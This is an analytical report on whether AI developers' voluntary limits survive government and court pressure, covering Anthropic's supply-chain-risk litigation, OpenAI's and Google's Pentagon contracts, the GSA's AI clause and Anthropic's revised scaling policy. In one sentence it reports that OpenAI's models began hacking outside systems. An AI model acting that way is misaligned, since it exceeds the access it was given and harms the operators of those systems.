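About a week after the California judgment, Lutnick said that Anthropic was back on the right side. But the next day Michael wrote on X that the company remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Lin had not ruled on the designation under the 2018 act, so Michael was right that Anthropic was still excluded.

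A company excluded under the act has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there the same day it filed in California, and asked the court to suspend the designation during the review.

The judges refused on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. For the next few months Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts, while Lin's injunction stopped other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

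The three judges seemed divided at the hearing on 19 May. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

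On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It also rejected the constitutional claims, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must mean something hostile too. The majority used a neutral dictionary definition, to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and read "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading,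 the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case.

The text gives the majority some support, because a person can "extract data" without malice, but the majority's reading is broad. It would also cover a mapping company that forbids customers to guide missiles with its maps, since that company too controls its product and refuses to allow a use. Henderson objected that a contractor would now count as a risk just for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. In her view, Congress wrote the act to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary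 when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were interpreting different laws. The word "adversary" in section 3252 helped Anthropic in California. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody could defend. But the judges also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon. Lin examined the record and concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. Katsas and Rao held that the department was owed "more deference" when it assesses national security.

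On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

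### Freedom from retaliation without a right to the contract

Lin's judgment does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. Her March injunction left the department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means, and in August she wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", which Anthropic had never contested. The Pentagon may make the all-lawful-uses clause a condition of every AI contract, and a developer that refuses the clause could lose all its military business without having its rights violated.

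The judgment protects the developer's business outside the Pentagon. The government may not respond to public criticism by ordering unrelated agencies to drop a product or telling private companies to cut ties with its maker. Anthropic can survive without the Pentagon's business, but it might not survive if every military contractor had to stop working with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

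A developer that rejects the clause without saying anything in public has weaker protection. The First Amendment ruling rests on Amodei's speech, so the developer would depend mainly on Lin's reading of section 3252 and on its right to a hearing. The Pentagon could avoid her reading by using only the 2018 act. Any challenge would then go to the D.C. Circuit. Unless the full court intervenes, openly insisting on a limit can be enough there to make a supplier a security risk.

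## How OpenAI's and Google's defence contracts treat the companies' own limits

Hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it gave up none of its own limits to get the deal. Google signed a similar deal two months later and, according to press reports, kept less control than OpenAI did.

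### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI also published the contract clauses meant to protect these limits, though not the whole contract, and the clauses are narrower than the red lines.

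The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not apply. The Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it "whenever it wants", as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out. The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way.

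In intelligence work, the Pentagon must follow the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. It may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for constrained monitoring. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March stating that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with data it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

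The sentence about purchased data is the firmest limit OpenAI has published, because it prohibits a specific practice instead of pointing to a law. Officials could not deliberately use OpenAI's model to track an American through phone location records bought from a data broker, even if the Pentagon's lawyers thought the purchase legal. But Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may leave the ban with little effect. If an analyst used the model to investigate a foreign suspect and it also described the Americans the suspect met, the Pentagon could call that incidental, and the published text does not define "domestic surveillance".

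| Published clause | Who first decides whether a use complies | If the law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful purposes | The Pentagon | The permitted uses probably change with it |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | The Pentagon, which also writes some of the rules | The ban probably shrinks if the rules loosen |
| No high-stakes decisions that require human approval | The Pentagon | The same |
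| Testing of autonomous systems under a Pentagon directive dated 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon | Disputed |
| Private information handled under surveillance law | The Pentagon | Congress, the president or the Pentagon could loosen different parts |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The Pentagon, including what counts as intentional | Unclear, because the ban names the conduct but must be "consistent with applicable laws" |

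### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says that loosening the rules later would not affect the contract, because it refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote in a reply on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), co-founders of Virgil Law, argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI's published wording does not tie the contract to the law as it stood at signing. In their view, a lawful purpose is ordinarily one that is lawful when somebody acts on it. Parties who want to keep the old law write a "freezing clause", which states that only the law on the signing date counts, and the text OpenAI published does not contain one. Such clauses appear mainly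 in international investment agreements, and experts they asked could not recall seeing one in US government procurement.

They also rely on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held that the railway no longer had to honour theirs. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that promised them favourable accounting treatment and required them to follow "all applicable statutes". Congress later abolished the treatment. Howard and Versweyveld read the decision to mean that the banks had to obey the new law, which left the question of whether the government owed them damages.

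The argument from the wording is stronger than the argument from the cases. Congress had forbidden what the Mottleys' contract required, so the railway could not keep its promise without breaking the law. OpenAI's users worry instead that the government will permit more. If Congress allowed fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still lawfully keep a promise not to run them on OpenAI's model. Customers often agree to do less with a product than the law allows. OpenAI could therefore have asked for a clause requiring the Pentagon to keep following its 2023 policy even if that policy was later replaced.

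Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the government. They cite the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government isn't liable when its public and general acts affect its own contracts. The doctrine would make it hard to win compensation after a new statute. It would less clearly let the Pentagon escape a specific promise just by rewriting an internal policy.

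OpenAI's best evidence for a freeze is that the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date. Howard and Versweyveld answer that the sentence merely describes the directive and doesn't oblige the Pentagon to keep following it. OpenAI has an argument, because the sentence uses the word "must". But the sentence only requires testing that autonomous systems perform as intended, so even if OpenAI is right, a freeze would preserve that testing standard and not its red line against autonomous weapons.

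The unpublished part of OpenAI's contract may contain a freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld would find that surprising, since the company presumably published the language that best supported its case.

### What OpenAI's technical controls add

In addition to the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running the models in the cloud, behind what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines, and that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude in this way, so OpenAI's arrangement is arguably better on this point.

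The controls have gaps, though. A classifier can detect a request to summarise 50 people's travel records, but it may be unable to determine whether the analyst has a court order. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on the device. That would keep OpenAI's model out of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre can still select targets for people to approve. Claude was already generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran through software from the defence contractor Palantir, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites.

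Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because it can stop a use before it happens, but she asks whether it would prevail if it blocked a lawful use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and Tillipman reads this as covering technical barriers as well as contract terms. Altman told OpenAI staff he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

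OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. By then the prohibited use would already have happened, and the Pentagon might not accept the termination. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that officials would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement.

### What a researcher proposed at Google

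In 2025, Google dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, so it had no published ban left for the Pentagon to override. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to restore limits before the company signed a classified deal. His proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, sets two standards.

The first would require a person to have real control over each decision to use force. A system would fail this requirement if it produced recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even with a human nominally in charge. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt. The second would forbid using AI to search bulk data and build profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of an investigation. It would cover purchased data and apply however an agency defines "collection". Analysing an individual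 American would require a judge's approval.

Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, these standards would stay the same if the Pentagon rewrote its policy. Google would not accept "all lawful use" as its own standard. If a customer insisted on the phrase, Google would ask to see the legal memos justifying the planned uses and decline any use that failed its standards. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the weapons standards. Sensitive uses would run only in the cloud, where Google could monitor and suspend them.

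A seven-member internal body would review contracts. Google could sign most of them before the review, but those that might involve targeting or bulk profiling would have to be reviewed first, usually within ten working days. The body could not block a deal. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive overruled the body, and changing its mandate would require 30 days' notice. Turner designed these rules so that management could not quietly drop them, as it had dropped the 2018 principles.

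Turner expected attorney-client privilege to shield the review body's findings from discovery because a company lawyer would attend. That looks optimistic, because privilege depends on whether people are seeking legal advice, as *Heppner* showed, and a lawyer's presence does not turn a business review into legal advice. The audits would also have needed the Pentagon's consent. Turner expected the Pentagon to want no terms at all, and it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on two terms.

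The proposal for a review body stalled before the Pentagon could object to it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but did not push for the review body.

### What Google signed

In late April 2026 Google made its Gemini models available on classified networks by amending an existing $200 million contract (eWeek, *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, 2026). The Information reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that it lets the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Hours earlier, more than 560 employees had published a letter opposing such an arrangement (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*).

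Google has not published the contract, so outsiders know its terms only from news reports. Particle.news' *Google Strikes Pentagon Deal To Run Gemini on Classified Networks*, a summary of those reports, describes language under which the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions. Android Authority (2026) reported that Google can recommend restrictions but has no say in how the Pentagon uses the models. If these accounts are right, the contract records Google's views but gives it no right to enforce them.

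Google also gave up the control OpenAI relies on most. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If Gemini refused to rank a list of people by how dangerous they seemed, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter, whereas OpenAI's published terms would allow it to decline such a request.

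A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That is much weaker than its old pledge, since nearly every surveillance programme has some human oversight. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could also point to the similar terms accepted by OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and to the legal and business risks of refusing.

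Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company can enforce a limit like this by itself by declining a project, but it has far less control over how a customer uses a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

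Turner judged Google's restrictions "even weaker than OpenAI's" and resigned. By August, several other employees had publicly said they had left over the deal too, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman regards these deals as a poor substitute for law. She calls the approach "regulation by contract" because the rules on military AI come from private negotiations with one supplier at a time. The terms of OpenAI's contract therefore do not govern the Pentagon's use of Google's Gemini, or vice versa. The public sees only what a company chooses to release. OpenAI did not disclose what type of agreement it had signed, which determines how it and the Pentagon would settle a dispute.

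Her main objection is about who interprets the terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires. If the Pentagon later changes its mind, it can act on its new reading at once, while OpenAI may wait months or years for a ruling. A developer's position can be weaker still when its model reaches the military inside another company's product, because the limits may be in a commercial agreement that the government never signed.

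Tillipman acknowledges that the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says. She wants Congress and the courts to decide how those laws apply when a model can analyse millions of records. In April, Axios found Congress far from passing any limits on military AI. Contracts are attractive in practice because they can be changed quickly, and OpenAI amended its own in days. But part of Tillipman's complaint is that a public backlash prompted that amendment, rather than any formal legal review.

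### The attempt to write the same rule into civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have prohibited the system from refusing tasks on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would have prevailed over any conflicting supplier terms. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, summarised the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

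The draft did not require developers to retrain their models or alter the weights. A developer could therefore probably have kept refusals trained into a model, but not a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. An agency and a supplier could also agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power might have kept some limits.

Small suppliers would have had less room to negotiate. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs document analysis software built on another developer's model. The company would have been responsible for that developer's compliance with the clause, even though it had accepted the developer's standard terms with a click and could not change them.

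After heavy criticism from industry, the GSA narrowed the licence. Its June revision limited the licence to each contract's purposes and the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A model's ordinary refusals seem to be part of the commercial product, so the revision no longer gave agencies a clear basis for demanding a version without them.

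The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which departs from its usual purchasing rules and takes effect without a full rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes and does not mention a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence. The government can suspend a model at any time, and suppliers have seven days to report any material change that weakens its safety guardrails.

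The final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Because the clause no longer includes the broad licence, fewer usage limits should conflict with it. A developer's ban on mass surveillance would probably still apply in a contract to summarise benefit claims, but an agency that ordered a surveillance tool would have a better argument that the ban did not apply.

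Tillipman had more influence over the GSA's clause than over the Pentagon's deals. The GSA took two rounds of public comments and adopted a definition of sensitive government information that closely resembles one she proposed at a hearing in July. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that she welcomed the clearer definition and the removal of most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also called the clause an improvement, but warned that an official could still use its requirement of "objectivity" to put political pressure on a supplier. The GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments but has not set a date.

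## What the cases show about relying on self-governance

The GSA's clause has applied only since October, so it is too early to tell how it will affect developers' usage policies. The earlier cases have developed enough to compare. The table omits Google's Pentagon deal because Google had dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance before signing.

| Promise or decision | Instrument, and who invoked it | What gave way | What held | Warning | How long it lasted |
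|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delete chats within 30 days | Preservation order, requested by news publishers | Deletion for personal, Team and ordinary API users | Enterprise, Edu and zero data retention; limits on training | None; OpenAI's notice came three weeks later | 13 May to 26 September 2025, but most of the saved chats remain in storage |
| OpenAI: keep chats confidential, with legal exceptions | Discovery order, requested by news publishers | Confidentiality of 20 million chats | De-identification; a protective order | About five weeks from order to delivery | Permanent |
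| OpenAI: give police chats only on valid legal process | Search warrant, Homeland Security | Privacy of one user's account | The need for a warrant | The law requires none; OpenAI promises notice unless barred | Permanent |
| Character.AI: not sell personal information for money | Bankruptcy sale, sought by the company | Control of adults' chats, if the court approves | Exclusion of under-18s' accounts | Eight weeks from filing to hearing | Permanent |
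| Google: keep search data to itself (a practice, not a pledge) | US antitrust judgment; EU Digital Markets Act | Exclusive control of the data | Anonymisation, audits, limits on resale | Months | Six years in the US; from January 2027 in the EU, unless a court intervenes |
| Anthropic: release a model that meets its own safety rules | Is-informed letter, Commerce Department | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models | None for users; 90 minutes for Anthropic | 18 days for Fable 5 |
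| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons | Supply chain risk designations, Pentagon | Anthropic's defence business | Both limits | Three days for Anthropic | Since February 2026; one designation remains |
| OpenAI: three red lines on military use | All-lawful-uses clause, Pentagon | Arguably the red lines' unconditional wording; OpenAI says nothing | Ban on deliberate tracking with purchased data; OpenAI's own filters | None before signing | Until the contract ends or changes |

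### What gave way quickly and what did not

OpenAI's promise to delete chats was the easiest of the privacy promises to override. Judge Wang stopped the deletions six days after the publishers raised the dispute again, before deciding whether the publishers needed the deleted chats. The publishers waited much longer to read conversations. They asked for chat logs in May 2024 and received the 20 million in December 2025. An order to keep data looks harmless to a judge, who can lift it later but can't recover deleted chats.

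The Commerce Department acted even faster, but users lost a product because of its letter, not a privacy safeguard. Both orders required a company to stop doing something, either deleting chats or running a model. OpenAI had to do some engineering to stop deleting chats. It is harder to make an unwilling company do something new. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits, and nine months after the ultimatum Anthropic still refuses.

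The orders did not affect chats that OpenAI never stored. A business customer with zero data retention did not need early notice or a sympathetic judge, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. None of the orders in the table made a company start recording conversations, but nobody seems to have pressed a judge to require that, so this protection has not yet been seriously tested.

Several orders took effect well before anyone could get a ruling on them. Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objection to the preservation order on 26 June 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported, 44 days after Judge Wang issued it. On 5 January 2026 he upheld the order to produce the 20 million conversations, three weeks after OpenAI had delivered a first, heavily redacted version. Legion sued over the Fable 5 order after 11 days and had no ruling when Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic got the quickest relief,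 when Judge Lin suspended three of the government's measures within a month of Hegseth's announcement.

### The argument against relying on a promise

The case against self-governance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A promise binds only the company that made it, so courts and agencies can disregard it.
2. When they do, the people who relied on it usually find out too late to object.
3. Even without outside pressure, the company can weaken the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.
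4. So nobody should depend on a promise alone where a failure would do serious or lasting harm.

Courts and agencies acted despite the developers' promises. Judges Wang and Stein treated users' privacy as a reason to add safeguards, but not to refuse the publishers. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) concludes that companies "cannot simply refuse to engage in discovery based on privacy concerns" and must propose workable safeguards, but it doubts whether any safeguard can protect people who reveal so much to a chatbot.

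Disregarding a company's promise is different from forcing the company to break it, though. The Pentagon could penalize Anthropic for keeping its limits but has not made it give them up. A smaller company might have had to accept the clause.

The claim about late warning fits the orders but not the slower cases. OpenAI's users learned of the preservation order about three weeks after it took effect, and Judge Wang rejected a user's request to join the case. In the slower cases, people had time to act, and they did. Kim's lawyers learned of the government's demand early enough to get OpenAI's response put on hold. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the states had weeks to object, and the company excluded the accounts of users under 18 from the sale.

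Whether companies weaken promises when nobody forces them to is a separate matter, and most of the evidence lies outside the table.

### Promises that companies weakened themselves

None of the orders in the table made a developer release a model it thought dangerous or skip a safety test. The law mostly overrode promises about privacy and about what customers may do with a model. It was usually the companies themselves that weakened promises about testing models and holding them back. No court had ordered OpenAI executives to ignore internal safety warnings, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that they brushed such warnings aside months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

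Some privacy complaints don't involve overrides either. In a proposed class action that Law360 reported, users object to a business practice, accusing OpenAI of letting outside companies review their chats. Anthropic also made its own decision to train on consumers' chats by default.

Nobody has compared the number of overrides with the number of failures of this kind. The closest thing to a broad measurement is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point for each question if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, contained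 enough evidence for a yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, though, so it had about five months to produce evidence. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

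These figures measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too high, because some questions are easy to satisfy and a document describing a practice does not prove that anyone follows it. The effect of the pledges is also unclear, since a company might have tested its models without them. The safest conclusion is that two years after the first pledges, outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept them.

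Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, is harsher in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, writing that most of the seven original signatories had quietly walked back their pledges by 2025. That claim is hard to reconcile with the study, in which six of the seven scored at least 60%, although the study's evidence stops at the end of 2024.

### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

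Anthropic, the company that has fought hardest for its limits on military use, also made the clearest retreat from a safety promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

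Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it says of the more demanding industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

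Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Suppose that Anthropic and a careless competitor are about to finish equally dangerous models. The old policy normally required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were adequate, but a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, neither condition for a delay is met, so Anthropic may go ahead without invoking an exception. According to Anthropic's change log, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

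Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that they were safe but did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
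- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons reflect the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford had described a year earlier, in which everyone is better off if all developers are careful, but each fears falling behind one that isn't. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. But a promise to stop matters most when competitors keep going. The old policy already let Anthropic out of its promise in that case, and the new one contains no promise to stop under those conditions.

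Pentagon pressure probably did not cause the revision, although it took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, the revision did not change the two military limits, and Anthropic had set at least one of the new goals by 19 February. In the terms used for the other cases, the revision was a retreat rather than an override.

Anthropic did add some checks. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and commission a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. The looser goals have also produced results, by Anthropic's own assessment. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

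The company has also done more than it promised. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Gantt had warned that shareholders would make costly limits harder to keep. The rise suggests that investors do not always punish caution, though one morning's trading does not refute Gantt's warning.

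The same announcement shows how much competition still limits what one company will do alone. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

These cases support the premise that companies can weaken promises when keeping them becomes expensive, though they sometimes don't, as Anthropic's military limits show. The conclusion holds for harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous model or the disclosure of someone's medical history. Promises can still protect users. OpenAI deleted chats for years before Judge Wang's order, and no court can now recover those chats.

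### Whether private limits can stand in for public law

Gantt has a different objection to self-governance, which would apply even if companies always kept their word. He agrees with Anthropic's limits on military use and calls the Pentagon's retaliation an abuse of power. But he argues that what the military may do with AI is a public decision, not Anthropic's, because the company's leaders are unelected, have no constitutional mandate and do not answer to voters. A new chief executive or board could also quietly drop the limits.

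He also fears that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to act. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans. His model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI.

The usual reply is that Congress has passed no such limits on military AI, so a contract is the only restraint. Gantt answers that the illusion of protection is more dangerous than having none. His own example weakens this argument, because the 1978 act came after the spying and did nothing for the people the agencies had already watched. A private limit might have protected some of them before the act passed.

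Private limits also seem unlikely to keep an issue out of public view. Americans heard about the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses because Anthropic had limits and refused to drop them. If a company had accepted the clause from the start, Congress would have had less to discuss. Gantt's argument is stronger for limits that a customer accepts without objection, since the public may never hear of them.

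His objection has less force against privacy promises, because OpenAI does not set national defence policy when it decides to delete customers' chats after 30 days. The objection also applies to some overrides, not only to companies. Commerce officials took Fable 5 offline under an unpublished standard, with doubtful authority from Congress. Gantt himself notes that Anthropic responded by asking for a transparent process set out in statute.

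For now, the US government has mostly chosen self-governance. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and mentions future laws only vaguely, according to Basu. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei called it "a start", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would turn several of Anthropic's voluntary steps into duties for all leading developers.

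Wildeford points out that aviation rules developed the same way, with airlines adopting safety practices voluntarily and regulators later building binding rules on them. But AI may not have the decades that aviation had. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) recommends a middle course in which independent bodies check companies against published standards. The organisation runs such programmes, so it stands to benefit, but outside checks would at least address the secrecy that Wang and colleagues found.

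### When an override is the better outcome

A voluntary commitment protects the people a company chose to protect, but other people have claims too. The news publishers needed evidence that only OpenAI held to prove how often ChatGPT copied their articles. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they now accuse the company of deleting chats and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. If the court agrees with the publishers, the preservation order will look less like an attack on privacy and more like a check on OpenAI that came too late.

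The Maine warrant is an easier case. Few people would want OpenAI's confidentiality to protect the administrator of sites for child sexual abuse material, and a judge had approved a search of one account. Bankruptcy can also help people a company has harmed. The 23andMe sale, for example, raised money for the victims of the company's data breach.

Even the Fable 5 order was based on the reasonable idea that a developer should not be the only judge of whether its model is safe. The problem was how Commerce carried it out.

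Not every override is a betrayal, since OpenAI had disclosed its exception for legal requirements. But a user who read that exception might have expected OpenAI to keep the chats of someone under investigation, and probably not those of nearly everyone on a personal plan because a newspaper had sued.

Courts have sometimes also sided with developers. Judge Lin ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for publicly defending its limits, though the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep treating the company as a security risk. When judges and regulators open up private data, they often attach conditions firmer than the promise they replace. In the ChatGPT and Google search cases, courts let outsiders see information that users had entrusted to one company, but a court can punish anyone who violates the protective order over the ChatGPT sample or Judge Mehta's limits on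 reselling the search data.

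## Technical designs that leave an order little to reach

A protective order helps users only after outsiders have received their conversations. A developer can also design its service so that it has little to hand over, by not storing conversations, deleting them early, or making them unreadable to its own staff.

### How the designs work

Zero data retention is the simplest design. Police with a warrant would get nothing because no copy exists. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), only eligible API customers can get zero data retention, so it does not help people who use ChatGPT on a personal plan.

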